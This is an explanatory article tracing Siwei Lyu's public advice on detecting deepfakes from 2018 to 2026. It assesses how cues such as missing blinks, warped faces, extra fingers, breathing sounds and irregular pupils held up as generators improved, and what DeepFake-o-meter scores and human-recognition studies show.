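# Siwei Lyu's public advice on spotting deepfakes, 2018 to 2026

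## 2018 to 2019: What deepfakes are, and the advice to watch for blinking

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit account that began posting face-swapped pornography in late 2017. By the middle of 2018, journalists were asking how viewers could recognize such videos, and Siwei Lyu was one of the researchers who answered publicly.

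Lyu works in media forensics, the study of how to tell whether a picture, video or recording is genuine. Hany Farid, a well-known researcher in the field, supervised his doctorate. Lyu gave the advice on blinking while he was at the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), where he directed a computer vision laboratory. He moved to the University at Buffalo in 2020. He is a SUNY Distinguished Professor there and co-directs the Center for Information Integrity, according to the university's *Deepfake Expert Siwei Lyu Featured in Popular Science*. His laboratory runs the DeepFake-o-meter, a free website for checking suspicious files.

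### Kinds of fake, and where the flaws come from

In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, his written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Lyu (2019) described three types of deepfake video. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the original expressions. A lip-sync fake uses real footage and changes only the mouth to match different speech. In what Lyu called head puppetry, one person's movements drive a synthetic video of another person's head. Two other kinds of fake matter for his later advice. A generator (the AI system that makes a fake) can produce an entire image or video, and a voice clone imitates a particular person's speech. Farid, who had taught Lyu, testified beside him and also warned the subcommittee about synthetic voices. By 2025, *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Lyu co-wrote, used "deepfake" for the whole range, including speech.

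For the hearing, Lyu's team made a video in which Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, appeared to cheer for Navy football. According to the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), the team searched the internet for about 30 minutes, found one suitable minute-long YouTube clip of Waltz, and ran its software for about eight hours on a computer worth about $3,000. The voice belonged to another congressman, Don Beyer, whose expressions the software had copied onto Waltz's face.

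Most face swaps at the time were made with free programs that used one method, which *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes step by step. The program finds the face in each frame and marks its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. It rotates and scales the face to a standard position, crops it to a small square and feeds it to a neural network. The network's encoder reduces the face to a code that holds the expression but not the identity. A decoder trained on pictures of a second person then draws that person's face with the same expression. Finally, the program warps the new face to the angle and size of the old one, trims it with a mask and smooths the edge.

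This process introduces flaws, called artifacts, at two points. A decoder learns from its training pictures, so whatever those pictures lack tends to be missing from the fake, which is why blinks were missing. Each round of cropping, warping and pasting is also an approximation, which can leave traces where the new face meets the old head. Lyu described flaws from the pasting a year later.

### The 2018 article on blinking

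According to Evans (2018), in *Programmers have created the ultimate tool of deception*, Lyu had been studying deepfakes for weeks, feeling that something about them was eerie, before he realized that the people in them did not blink. Lyu, his Albany colleague Ming-Ching Chang and their doctoral student Yuezun Li wrote a paper, which the university publicized on 20 June 2018. Lyu then explained the finding for general readers on The Conversation, a site where academics write about their research. Other outlets reprinted the piece, and The World's *Siwei Lyu* page dates its copy 5 September 2018.

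Lyu wrote in *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye* that a healthy adult blinks once every 2 to 10 seconds, and that each blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. A generator learns a face from photos on the internet, and few of those show closed eyes, partly because eyes are open most of the time. *In Ictu Oculi* (Latin for "in the blink of an eye"), a research paper by Li, Chang and Lyu, estimates that with an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, about 7.5% of photos would catch a blink. The share online is lower still because photographers seldom publish those shots. A generator trained on such photos had few examples of closed eyes to learn from, so the faces it made rarely blinked.

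The detector in the paper works on a sequence of frames:

1. It finds the face in every frame, marks the landmarks and rotates and scales the face so that the eyes lie level and the face is always about the same size.
2. It cuts out a rectangle around each eye.
3. One neural network turns each eye picture into a set of features. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, reads those features in order and gives the probability that the eye is closed.
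4. It counts a blink whenever that probability peaks above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames, which at 30 frames a second is under a quarter of a second.

The memory helps when the eye is small or unclear in a single frame. If the eye did not appear to be closing in the preceding frames, it is probably still open.

Li and colleagues ran the detector on 49 genuine videos, averaging ten seconds each, and 49 face swaps they had made from them. It counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the genuine videos and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, the rate taken as normal for humans. The test was somewhat favorable to the method, because the genuine clips were mostly interviews and presentations, in which people blink more than usual, and all the fakes came from one program.

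Lyu's article also gave a hard-to-trace detection rate of "over 95 percent". *In Ictu Oculi* has no such number for telling fake videos from real ones. Its best score, 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, measures how well the networks separated open eyes from closed eyes in test videos containing 32 blinks. The 95 percent figure follows a sentence about training on open and closed eyes, so it may well refer to eyes too, though most readers will have taken it as the share of deepfakes caught.

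### How much a missing blink proves

Lyu described software for detecting deepfakes. He told readers what normal blinking looks like but did not ask them to time it, and he hoped computers would help people tell true from false. Some of the press presented the finding as something people could check by eye. Gizmodo called the lack of blinking a flaw "even the average person would notice."

A genuine ten-second clip may show no blinks. The Register's *The eyes have it* reported in June 2018 that an early version of the paper gave an average of 17 blinks a minute, with more during conversation and fewer during reading. At that rate, a ten-second clip would contain an average of 17 × 10/60, or about 2.8 blinks. If blinks occur at random, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number, so about 6% of genuine clips would show none. A person who blinks six times a minute,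 the slow end of the range in Lyu's article, would average one blink in ten seconds, and about 37% of that person's genuine clips would show none.

The same calculation shows that looking for missing blinks would also miss many fakes. At 3.4 blinks a minute, about 57% of ten-second fakes would contain no blink, and 43% would contain at least one. So a ten-second clip without a blink was roughly ten times as likely to come from one of these fakes as from an average speaker, but only about one and a half times as likely as from a slow blinker. A longer clip helps a good deal, because over 30 seconds the slow blinker's chance of not blinking drops to 5%, and the average speaker's is close to zero. The formula assumes a constant blink rate, but real rates shift with what a person is doing, which tends to make long gaps more common.

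Even in 2018, a blink did not prove that a video was real, a point Lyu returned to years later. The cue also applied only to generated faces. In a lip-sync fake, the eyes come from the original footage, so they blink as the real person did.

### How long the cue lasted

Lyu never offered blinking as a lasting cue. "It's not a permanent solution, because technology will improve," he wrote, and in the same article he explained that forgers could fix the flaw by training the generator on pictures with closed eyes, or on video. Deepfakes with more normal blinking appeared after the paper came out, according to Verizon's *Media Forensics*, a company page about his work. In November 2018 Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, noted that forgers could get around the blink test by deliberately adding closed-eye images. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *in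 ictu oculi*, the slides for a conference talk that December, conceded that forgery technology "catches up quickly" and argued only that the discovery made deepfakes harder to produce. By June 2019 Lyu was telling general readers that the latest deepfakes had adapted. The cue was useful for at most about a year after the first paper, and probably for a few months against a careful forger.

The advice to watch for blinking continued to circulate after the sign stopped being reliable. In October 2019, News Literacy Matters (2019), a site hosted by the City University of New York, still credited Lyu with discovering "one reliable tell: blinking."

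### The 2019 article: warped faces, noses and noise

Lyu's next explainer, *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*, appeared in The Conversation in June 2019. Despite its title, it mostly described detection by software. Lyu mentioned two signs a viewer might notice, blurry borders and artificially smooth skin, and explained that they appear when a program has had to distort the fake face severely to make it fit. Gentler distortion also leaves evidence, and he wrote that his group's algorithm could find it "even when people can't see the differences." The article therefore gave viewers less to work with than the 2018 advice, since a person can at least count blinks.

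The evidence is a mismatch in sharpness. Deepfake generators saved computing time by drawing every face at one small fixed size, typically 64 or 128 pixels square. The program then warped that face to fit the head in the video, which left the face region at a different resolution from the hair, neck and background around it. Li and Lyu trained neural networks to compare the two regions, using 24,442 ordinary face photos and no deepfakes. They made the "fake" half of each training batch by scaling the face, blurring it slightly and warping it back into place.

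They report results as area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Their best network on single frames scored 97.4% on the 49 fake and 49 real videos from the blinking work. The cue was already weaker in larger synthetic faces. On a second collection, the same network scored 99.9% when the fakes used 64-pixel faces and 93.2% when they used 128-pixel faces, while a simpler network dropped from 84.6% to 57.4%.

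The other flaw concerned the direction of the head. A face swap replaces only the middle of the face, so the eyes, nose and mouth come from the generator while the outline of the jaw comes from the original person. Yang, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, measured how far the generator moved the central facial landmarks and found an average shift of about 1.5 pixels in a 64-pixel image. Their software estimates the head's direction twice, once from the central landmarks and once from the whole face. The two estimates were mostly within about 11 degrees of each other in real pictures and between 11 and 23 degrees apart in most fakes (converted from the paper's cosine distances of 0.02 and 0.08). These angles are differences between two calculations, so a viewer would not see a head twisted by that amount. Yang and colleagues wrote that the landmark errors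 may not be directly visible to human eyes. On 14 real and 14 fake videos held back for the test, the detector scored 89.0% on single frames and 97.4% on whole videos.

Lyu's remaining proposal was to spoil the pictures used to train deepfake generators. Makers of deepfakes use automatic face finders to collect thousands of pictures of their target, and *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to mislead this software. The method calculates how small changes to the pixels would alter the software's confidence that it has found a face. It then adjusts the picture, too slightly for people to notice, until the software misses real faces and reports faces in parts of the background or clothing. A generator trained on the resulting images should produce worse fakes. Lyu imagined a social media site offering users this protection when they upload pictures.

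The strongest form of the method requires knowing the inner details of the face finder. For cases where less is known, the researchers relied on the fact that most face finders share a few basic network designs. Lyu said in his testimony that a determined forger can still get around the method slowly by marking the face by hand in every frame, which means 1,500 times for a one-minute video at 25 frames a second. The noise also doesn't protect pictures that are already online without it, and one minute of YouTube footage had been enough for the Waltz video.

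### Could forgers fix the new flaws?

Lyu said the warping and head-direction papers described flaws "that can't be fixed easily by the fakers." His own laboratory tested this claim within months. For Celeb-DF, a collection of 5,639 face swaps of celebrities released in November 2019, Li and colleagues improved the standard method. They raised the size of the synthetic face to 256 pixels, matched its color to the surrounding skin, drew a better mask and smoothed the flicker between frames. These changes required a larger network and longer training, but no new kind of generator. They then ran the existing detectors, without retraining them, on Celeb-DF and the older collections. The scores below are AUC on single frames, in percent.

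| Collection of fakes | Released | Face-warping detector | Head-direction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV (the 49 fakes from Albany) | November 2018 | 97.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepFake-TIMIT, higher quality | December 2018 | 93.2 | 53.2 |
| FaceForensics++, deepfake part | January 2019 | 80.1 | 47.3 |
| Google and Jigsaw | September 2019 | 74.3 | 56.1 |
| Facebook challenge, first release | October 2019 | 72.7 | 55.9 |
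| Celeb-DF | November 2019 | 56.9 | 54.6 |

The warping flaw was real, but it faded as the fakes improved. On Celeb-DF, the detector did little better than guessing. An updated version scored 64.6%, so some trace of the flaw survived, but heavy compression of the kind common in online videos lowered that score to 47.2%. A few months of ordinary engineering had removed most of what the software relied on, so Lyu seems to have been too confident when he used the word "easily".

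In the head-direction column, by contrast, the detector was close to guessing on everything except the Albany videos, including on two collections that were already public when Lyu wrote the June article. Lutz and Bassett worked out why in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses* (2021). Every fake in the Albany set carried the face of the actor Nicolas Cage. When Lutz and Bassett gave the original detector 111 genuine photos, 56 of them of Cage, it reliably marked the ones of Cage as fake. Cage's face also appears, pasted onto Elon Musk's head, in the illustration of misalignment that ran with Time's *'Deepfakes' Are Videos Designed to Trick You Into Thinking They're Real* (2019).

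Lutz and Bassett also found a geometrical error. In 96% of the training frames, at least one of the two estimates had the head facing away from the camera. In the Albany set, the two estimates happened to disagree about this much more often for fakes, which gave the detector an accidental clue. Lutz and Bassett corrected the error and retrained the detector on four newer collections, but it still scored between 28% and 63%. They found no difference in estimated head direction between real and fake faces in any of the four. Forgers probably never needed to fix this flaw in their fakes, because there is little sign that it existed outside one small set of videos.

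Lyu was more cautious before Congress that September than he had been in June. He testified that no single method would be a "silver bullet" and that detectors with promising scores on research datasets had not yet proven effective on deepfakes in real life. He added that attackers seemed to have the advantage, since they could adjust their generators whenever researchers published a new detection method.

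## 2020 to mid-2024: Advice on fake photos, voices and recorded video

In July 2020, with a US presidential election approaching, Lyu expected the difficulty of making deepfakes to limit their use in politics. Lyu (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race* that making one still took time, resources and skill, whereas anyone could attach a false story to an old photo. He also thought fact-checkers could usually expose a deepfake by comparing it with other sources. He worried more about a fake that someone had retouched by hand, or one released within a few hours of voting.

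In the article, published in Scientific American, Lyu gave readers no cues to look for and acknowledged the limits of detection software. The winning entry in that year's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, reached an average precision of 82.56%, but its accuracy fell to 65.18% on new videos. Lyu added that such averages do not show how well a detector will work on a single, carefully retouched fake.

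Lyu's argument about cost held up for three or four years. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. By then Lyu had made a similar point with a fake of his own, in which the Buffalo Bills quarterback Josh Allen announces that his team won a game it had lost. *Journalists turn to AI expert Lyu to spot deepfakes* (Dinki, 2023) reports that ChatGPT wrote the words, other programs cloned the voice and matched the lips, and every tool was free and ran in a web browser. Lyu's worry about timing held up better than his argument about cost, since the New Hampshire calls went out shortly before the vote.

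By late 2023 journalists were asking Lyu every week to check suspicious files. When Agence France-Presse sent him pictures of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris celebrating Donald Trump's indictment, he ran them through several detectors and pointed out that Harris's hand appeared to have six fingers. His laboratory tells reporters only whether it has found evidence of generative AI, never that a file is real or fake. His conversations with the press in 2024 led to two guides for general readers, one in The Markup in April and one in The Guardian in June.

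### Voices

Lyu had once thought that people would catch fake voices more easily than fake faces. In Forcepoint's *It's All in the (Deepfake) Experience*, an interview apparently recorded in spring 2022, he said that ears are very sensitive to small flaws, while eyes tend to miss a few wrong pixels. He warned that voice software was catching up and that a casual listener might already miss the signs. Hany Farid, who was less cautious, recalls on a University of California page that he told a team of researchers in early spring 2022 not to worry about cloned voices, and that within months the clones were "shockingly good."

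By March 2024 Lyu was saying that audio is harder to judge than pictures or video. He told a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that a viewer can pause a video or study a photo, but a phone call is heard only once, and the person who answers may have no recording to check (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

The Markup's *Deepfakes* (2024) passed on two things to listen for. One is background noise, which many voice programs reproduced poorly, so a call with complete silence behind the voice is suspicious if the caller claims to be outdoors. The other is the small sounds people make between words, such as breathing and licking their lips. The Guardian's guide listed a flat tone as another cue. Farid's colleagues found some support for that cue when they compared real and cloned recordings, because the real voices often paused more and varied more in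 volume.

The reliability of the breathing cue depends on how a voice clone was made. A text-to-speech program starts from written words, which contain no breaths, so it has to generate them. A voice-conversion program starts from a recording of another person and changes only whose voice it sounds like. Lyu told Tuquero that voice conversion keeps the emotion and breathing pattern of the original speech. A converted voice can therefore have normal breathing for the same reason that a lip-sync fake has normal blinking. Text-to-speech programs have also improved, and The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes cloned voices with breaths and pauses.

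Background noise isn't much of a guide either. Many phones filter it out of genuine calls, and a forger can add it to a fake. A detector from the company AI or Not labeled the Biden recording "likely human," a mistake the company's head blamed on the amount of noise in the recording.

### Photos

For photos, the Guardian guide told readers to check hands, teeth, hair and shadows, and to look for crooked lines and a glossy finish. In Futurum Careers' podcast *Professor Siwei Lyu*, Lyu explains such errors in general terms, saying that image generators learn "without actually understanding." They learn what hands and sunlit streets usually look like, but they have no rule that a hand has five fingers or that a person standing in the sun casts a shadow. This probably also explains the crooked lines, since the generator doesn't work from a plan of the room. Gloss and odd hair are weaker evidence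 because retouching and beauty filters also smooth fine texture in real photos.

When Reuters asked Lyu about a fake picture of France's president, Emmanuel Macron, greeting Iran's supreme leader, he said Macron's teeth looked unnatural. He said in the University at Buffalo's *Image of France’s Macron greeting Iran’s Khamenei is AI-generated* (2024) that this was possibly because generators had been trained on too few pictures of faces from the side. The missing blinks of 2018 also came from a gap in the training pictures.

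An earlier cue for spotting fake portraits was mismatched reflections in the eyes. Because the two eyes are close together, a lamp or window should leave nearly the same reflection in both. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which then produced most fake portraits, often created two different reflections. Lyu told Forcepoint that he noticed this after staring at many such faces. A forger could copy one eye onto the other, but the reflections in a real photo differ by a slight shift that software can calculate, so an exact copy is suspicious too.

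In the same interview, Lyu said that the latest GANs had already mostly fixed the reflections, though he could still see small errors. He also doubted that people should have to make such checks themselves, and said the goal was to build these cues into software. Futurum Careers' *Detecting deepfakes*, a brochure from about late 2023 for school students, still recommended checking reflections. It also presented missing blinks as fairly easy to spot, although the University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society* (2023) reported at about the same time that generators had fixed their blinking errors.

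### How the hand cue aged

In December 2022 Lyu said he had not seen "a single example" of deepfake software that could create realistic human hands. He was talking about video, and meant the flexibility and gestures of real hands as well as their shape. The comment appeared in New Scientist, and Tausi Insider's copy of the article, *AI spots deepfake videos of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy* (2022), is dated 7 December. The article described a detector that Farid and Matyáš Boháček had trained on more than eight hours of Zelenskyy's speeches. The detector checks whether his gestures, face and voice go together as they usually do, for instance whether his right eyebrow rises when he lifts his left hand.

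Still pictures improved first. Velie (2023) reported in *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands* that the image generator Midjourney had released a version in March 2023 that could draw hands with five fingers, though not every time. Extra fingers still gave away some fakes that year, including the six-fingered Harris picture. In June 2024 Lyu told The Guardian that extra fingers were becoming less common.

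As the finger cue weakened, people also began citing it to claim that genuine photos were fake. In September 2024 a post on X mockingly suggested that a picture of relatives of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, was AI-generated because some of them seemed to have four fingers. Lead Stories (2024) found a sharper copy in which the supposed errors disappeared. One woman's little finger was out of view. Five normal fingers are very weak evidence that a photo is real, and a missing finger is much weaker evidence of a fake than a clearly drawn sixth one, since fingers are often hidden behind each other or behind someone's shoulder.

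Malformed hands are still occasionally a useful cue. In April 2026 Lyu told Reuters that a picture supposedly showing rescued US airmen was probably AI-generated, partly because a hand had malformed, jointless fingers. The University at Buffalo's *No evidence that photos of rescued U.S. air crew are authentic* (2026) lists several other reasons, including a floating microphone and a US flag with the wrong number of stars and stripes, which a viewer can check against the real flag.

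### Recorded video

For video, The Markup advised watching the mouth, especially on words with a B or a P. A speaker has to close both lips to make either sound, and in a fake they may stay open. The closure lasts roughly a tenth of a second, or about three frames of ordinary video, so a lip-sync program has to time it exactly, and a viewer probably has to slow the video down to check it. A badly synchronized soundtrack can produce the same mismatch in a genuine clip. Software from Lyu's laboratory checks for a related flaw by comparing the mouth in neighboring frames, and in frames from elsewhere in the video where it is open by a similar amount.

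The Guardian guide also mentioned jagged edges around the head, which are left over from the pasting step in a face swap.

### What the DeepFake-o-meter scores mean

Lyu's laboratory also offered the public its software through a website. *DeepFake-o-meter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which had no audio detectors. *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version with 18 detectors for images, video and audio, some from Lyu's group and others from researchers elsewhere. A user uploads a file and chooses which detectors to run, and each one returns a percentage.

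The Guardian tried it on three well-known fakes, using two clips of the Biden call:

| Fake | Detectors run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, short clip | 5 | 1 scored above 50% |
| Biden robocall, longer clip | 5 | 3 scored above 90% |
| Photo of Trump with Black voters | 7 | 5 scored 0% |
| Video of Zelenskyy surrendering | 6 | 3 scored above 90% |

A user who called a file fake only when most of the detectors scored it above 90% would have caught only the longer robocall clip. Accepting a single high score as proof would have caught more, but every file in the test was fake, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Suppose each of five detectors wrongly flags 10% of genuine files and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them flags a genuine file is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real detectors often share training data, so their mistakes will overlap and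 the true figure would differ, but running more detectors and believing the highest score clearly raises the risk of a false alarm.

Ju and colleagues also explain that a detector's percentage reflects how closely a file resembles the real or fake examples in its training data, which isn't what most people will assume. A 0% may only mean that the detector wasn't trained on that kind of fake. Three of the six image detectors in their list were trained only on GAN images, while popular generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion use diffusion, a different method. Some detectors do work on images from new generators, so this may only partly explain the five zeros on the Trump photo. GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, shows a similar failure, in which a tool built for wholly AI-generated images rated a frame from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as probably real.

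Results in other tests were also uneven. Tuquero ran the robocall through four free tools in March 2024. Only the DeepFake-o-meter flagged the recording, with a score of 69.7%. ElevenLabs' tool gave a 2% probability that the company's software had made the voice, although it had. Lyu said that compressing an audio file can destroy the traces detectors rely on. The university later publicized the 69.7% as the best result of the four, but The Guardian's short clip suggests that a user who picked another detector on the same site might well have seen a score below 50%. In August 2025, testers for DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* ran ten files through all six audio detectors then on the site. The scores for a single file sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%, and the testers could not work out how to count the site's right and wrong answers.

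When The Guardian raised the mixed results, Lyu replied that a false image of reliability is worse than low reliability. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024) gives an example of what he meant. NPR sent 84 short clips, about half of them cloned, to three commercial services. One of them, AI Voice Detector, advertised accuracy above 90% but got 20 clips wrong. The company then withdrew the claim and began to label middling scores "inconclusive." Under the new rules it got 47 clips right and 5 wrong, and gave no answer on 32. It was right less often than before, but would have misled a user much less often.

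Showing every detector's score is more honest than giving one number that hides their disagreement, and the University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024) quotes Lyu as saying that users can make their own decision. But this leaves the hardest part, interpreting the scores, to the person with the least training. Users would do well to upload the earliest and best copy available, check what kind of fake each detector was trained on, and treat a split result as inconclusive.

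### Advice that needs no cue

The most durable advice in the 2024 guides was to check who is calling, which doesn't depend on hearing or seeing a flaw. Lyu told The Markup that if a relative calls and something sounds off, people should hang up and call that relative. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says more strongly, "Don't trust the voice." It tells people to use a number they already know and, if nobody answers, to try another family member. NPR also suggests that families agree in advance on questions a scammer could not answer. Better voice cloning doesn't make calling the real person's phone less effective, but people who call back only when the voice sounds wrong lose much of that protection.

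For a political message or viral clip, Lyu recommended doing a quick search and checking reputable news outlets. He told Tuquero that people should ask where a call came from and whether independent sources support it. Such checks can take too long to prevent harm. In January 2024, a recording spread in which the principal of a Maryland high school seemed to make racist remarks. He denied making them but still received death threats. According to CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), police consulted two forensics experts and the FBI, and officials did not announce that the recording was fake until late April.

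Lyu advised using software and human judgment together in cases like this, because algorithms can find statistical traces that people can't see or hear, while people know how the world works. When a fake picture of Senator Rand Paul in a red bathrobe circulated in 2023, software from Lyu's laboratory flagged badly joined steps in the background but missed the senator's oddly curved thumb. A study described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* found a similar division. On still images of faces, people did no better than chance, while two algorithms scored about 97% and 79%. On 70 short videos, roughly 1,900 people did better than the algorithms.

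Neither example tests whether a person using a detector does better than the person or the detector alone. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when a score matched their first impression. A person who writes down what seems wrong with a file before running the software at least forms a judgment that the score hasn't influenced.

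## Late 2024 to November 2025: The warning against relying on single cues

By late 2024, Lyu was warning that his best-known finding, about blinking, could mislead people. After the research became widely known, he said, people began to think that "if there's a good eye blinking, it must not be a deepfake," which he called "the danger." Fakes had been blinking for years by then, so people who half remembered the 2018 advice could be more likely to trust a fake than people who had never heard it.

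Lyu spoke to Mashable, a technology and culture site, for its guide to AI-generated videos. A reposted copy, Creative Collaboration's *How to identify AI-generated videos* (2024), is dated 2 November 2024. Lyu said he wanted to raise awareness but did not want people to "latch on particular artifacts," since developers would fix them. He thought it more important for people to remember that anything they see could be AI-generated, and so to check who is sharing a video, whether that person is reliable, and whether other sources have the same story or have verified it some other way. The guide also recommends searching for views of the same event from other angles because, as Lyu put it, "a deepfake only looks real from one angle." A forger could generate a second view, but matching its people, objects and timing to the first is harder than making one convincing clip.

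Mashable revised the guide the following year, and Creative Collaboration's *How to identify AI-generated videos* (2025) is a copy of the new edition from 22 August. The new edition describes morphing faces and shape-shifting objects as much rarer than before, and adds a section on watermarks and other labels. It omits two remarks by Hany Farid from the first edition. He had told people to be suspicious of ten-second clips, because text-to-video programs could not yet produce a continuous one-minute shot, and he had predicted that the situation would change within six months.

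Lyu's quotes, including his advice on teeth and faces, stayed the same. Readers in August 2025 therefore got undated cues that were more than nine months old, even though the article warned that cues go out of date. His advice to check the source was much less outdated.

### How a cue turns into false reassurance

Lyu's concern is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a viewer sees 100 fake clips and 100 genuine ones, and 5 of the genuine clips show odd blinking. If the fakes come from an early generator, 90 of them show it too. The other 10 fakes and 95 genuine clips show normal blinking, so a clip with normal blinking has a 10/105 chance of being fake, or about 10%. If the fakes come from a later generator, only 10 of them show odd blinking. Then 90 fakes and 95 genuine clips show normal blinking, and the chance rises to 90/185, or about 49%.

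| Invented example | Early generator | Later generator |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes with odd blinking | 90% | 10% |
| Genuine clips with odd blinking | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a clip with odd blinking is fake | 95% | 67% |
| Chance that a clip with normal blinking is fake | 10% | 49% |

Before looking at the eyes, the viewer would have put the chance that the video was fake at 50%. Normal blinking has become almost worthless as evidence, but a viewer who learned the cue from early fakes will still treat it as a strong sign that a video is real.

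Odd blinking, on the other hand, is still some evidence of a fake in the later case, so Lyu could reasonably keep describing flaws while telling people not to trust a clip that lacked them. How strongly a flaw suggests a fake depends on how often genuine footage shows it and how common fakes are. If only 5% of the clips in a feed were fake, a clip with odd blinking would have less than a 10% chance of being fake, even though the cue had not changed.

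Checking more cues helps less than one might expect. If five cues were each as weak as blinking in the later case and occurred independently, about 59% of fakes and 77% of genuine clips would pass all five checks. A clip that passed would still have a 43% chance of being fake in the half-and-half mix, and 23% of genuine clips would fail at least one check.

### The cues Lyu kept giving

For lip-sync fakes, Lyu told Mashable to look for irregular teeth, teeth whose number changes during the video, or a wobble in the lower half of the face. The software has to line up the new mouth with a moving head, and he said people can see even a small misalignment. For fully generated videos, he suggested looking for warped or unnaturally smooth objects, and for people whose size changes as they walk around a building.

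He gave a longer list in HuffPost's *10 Little Ways To Tell If A Photo Or Video Is AI* in March 2025. He recommended dragging the progress bar slowly to compare the teeth from frame to frame, and checking whether an open mouth contains a tongue or just a dark space. He said that in pictures of people hugging, arms may be twisted together or far too long. He still described AI voices as lacking the sound of breathing, though that cue was already unreliable for voices converted from another person's speech. He added that a file with none of these signs could still be fake.

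The same article mentions blinking, but that tip came from Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University. Yang advised looking for blinks at a fixed interval, such as one every ten seconds. Seeing three such blinks takes at least 20 seconds of the same face, and many generated clips would not show one face for that long.

In November 2025, Lyu gave cues for spotting AI-generated animal videos in the Popular Science article *AI videos of animals could be dangerous. Here’s how to spot them*. He said that animals may move too smoothly or defy physics, shadows and reflections may not fit the surroundings, and fur or feathers may blur or repeat. Some of these cues are much more useful than others. A reflection of something that isn't there is hard to explain in a genuine video, whereas blurry fur is common in compressed footage.

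People also already doubt nature videos too much. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants recognized only about 48% of the real nature clips as real, compared with 64% of real clips overall. Telling such viewers to watch for smooth movement and soft fur could well make them reject more genuine wildlife footage.

### Do irregular pupils still give fakes away?

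The pupil cue in the HuffPost article came from Lyu's research. He said human pupils are almost perfectly round, while AI-generated faces tend to have irregular ones. *Eyes Tell All* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a paper Lyu co-wrote, attributed the irregular shape to GAN training, which doesn't require pupils to be round.

Their software outlines each pupil and finds the ellipse that fits it best, since a round pupil looks elliptical from an angle. It then takes a band 4 pixels wide just inside the edge of each shape. If *A* is the band from the pupil and *B* the band from the ellipse, the score is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and a low score suggests a fake.

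Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,600 real faces and 1,600 faces from StyleGAN2, then the leading generator of fake portraits. The AUC was 91%; guessing would give 50%. They used only pictures where the software could find the pupils, and they warned that eye disease, poor lighting or an awkward angle could make a real pupil look irregular. They wrote that the flaw was universal in known GANs, "at least for now."

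That result is weak evidence about the pictures people were seeing in 2025, because most popular image generators had moved from GANs to diffusion. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) lists pupil shape among earlier eye cues and proposes a different one, whether the eyes and heads of two people looking at each other line up. Irregular pupils may still appear in some newer fakes, but Lyu's general statement about AI-generated faces went beyond his laboratory's evidence. Pupil shape is also hard to judge in small pictures. The test images were 1,024 pixels square, and in a similar portrait 100 pixels across, a pupil would be about two pixels wide.

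It is also unclear how well people can use the cue, even on GAN faces. *Eyes Tell All* describes it as effective for humans and cites *Open-Eye* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a website built to test this. Visitors judge 20 faces, take a short lesson on pupils and judge the same 20 faces again. The paper gives no results, and any improvement would be hard to interpret because visitors might remember some of the faces.

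Guo and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which 315 people, after seeing a few examples, scored about 50% on a mix of StyleGAN2 and real faces. Another 170, who received feedback on their answers and a tutorial on specific flaws, did only slightly better. Guo and colleagues thought that clearer hints, such as pupil shape, might help more. That is plausible for a flaw that nearly every fake shares, but the lesson would lose its value once generators changed.

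### How well people recognize newer fakes

For video, the best evidence on American adults comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025 they showed 973 people everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, mixed with real footage of similar scenes. Each person judged nine fake and nine real clips without sound.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested videos of a single person speaking, made with seven recent generators. An estimated 118 students, some of whom took part more than once, judged muted five-second clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) used conditions closer to ordinary viewing. Their 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, each watched four videos of public figures, two real and two fake, with the sound on.

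| Experiment | Fakes recognized | Real videos recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% (average of three methods) | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues, new fakes | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Chen and Goh | 72% | 79% |

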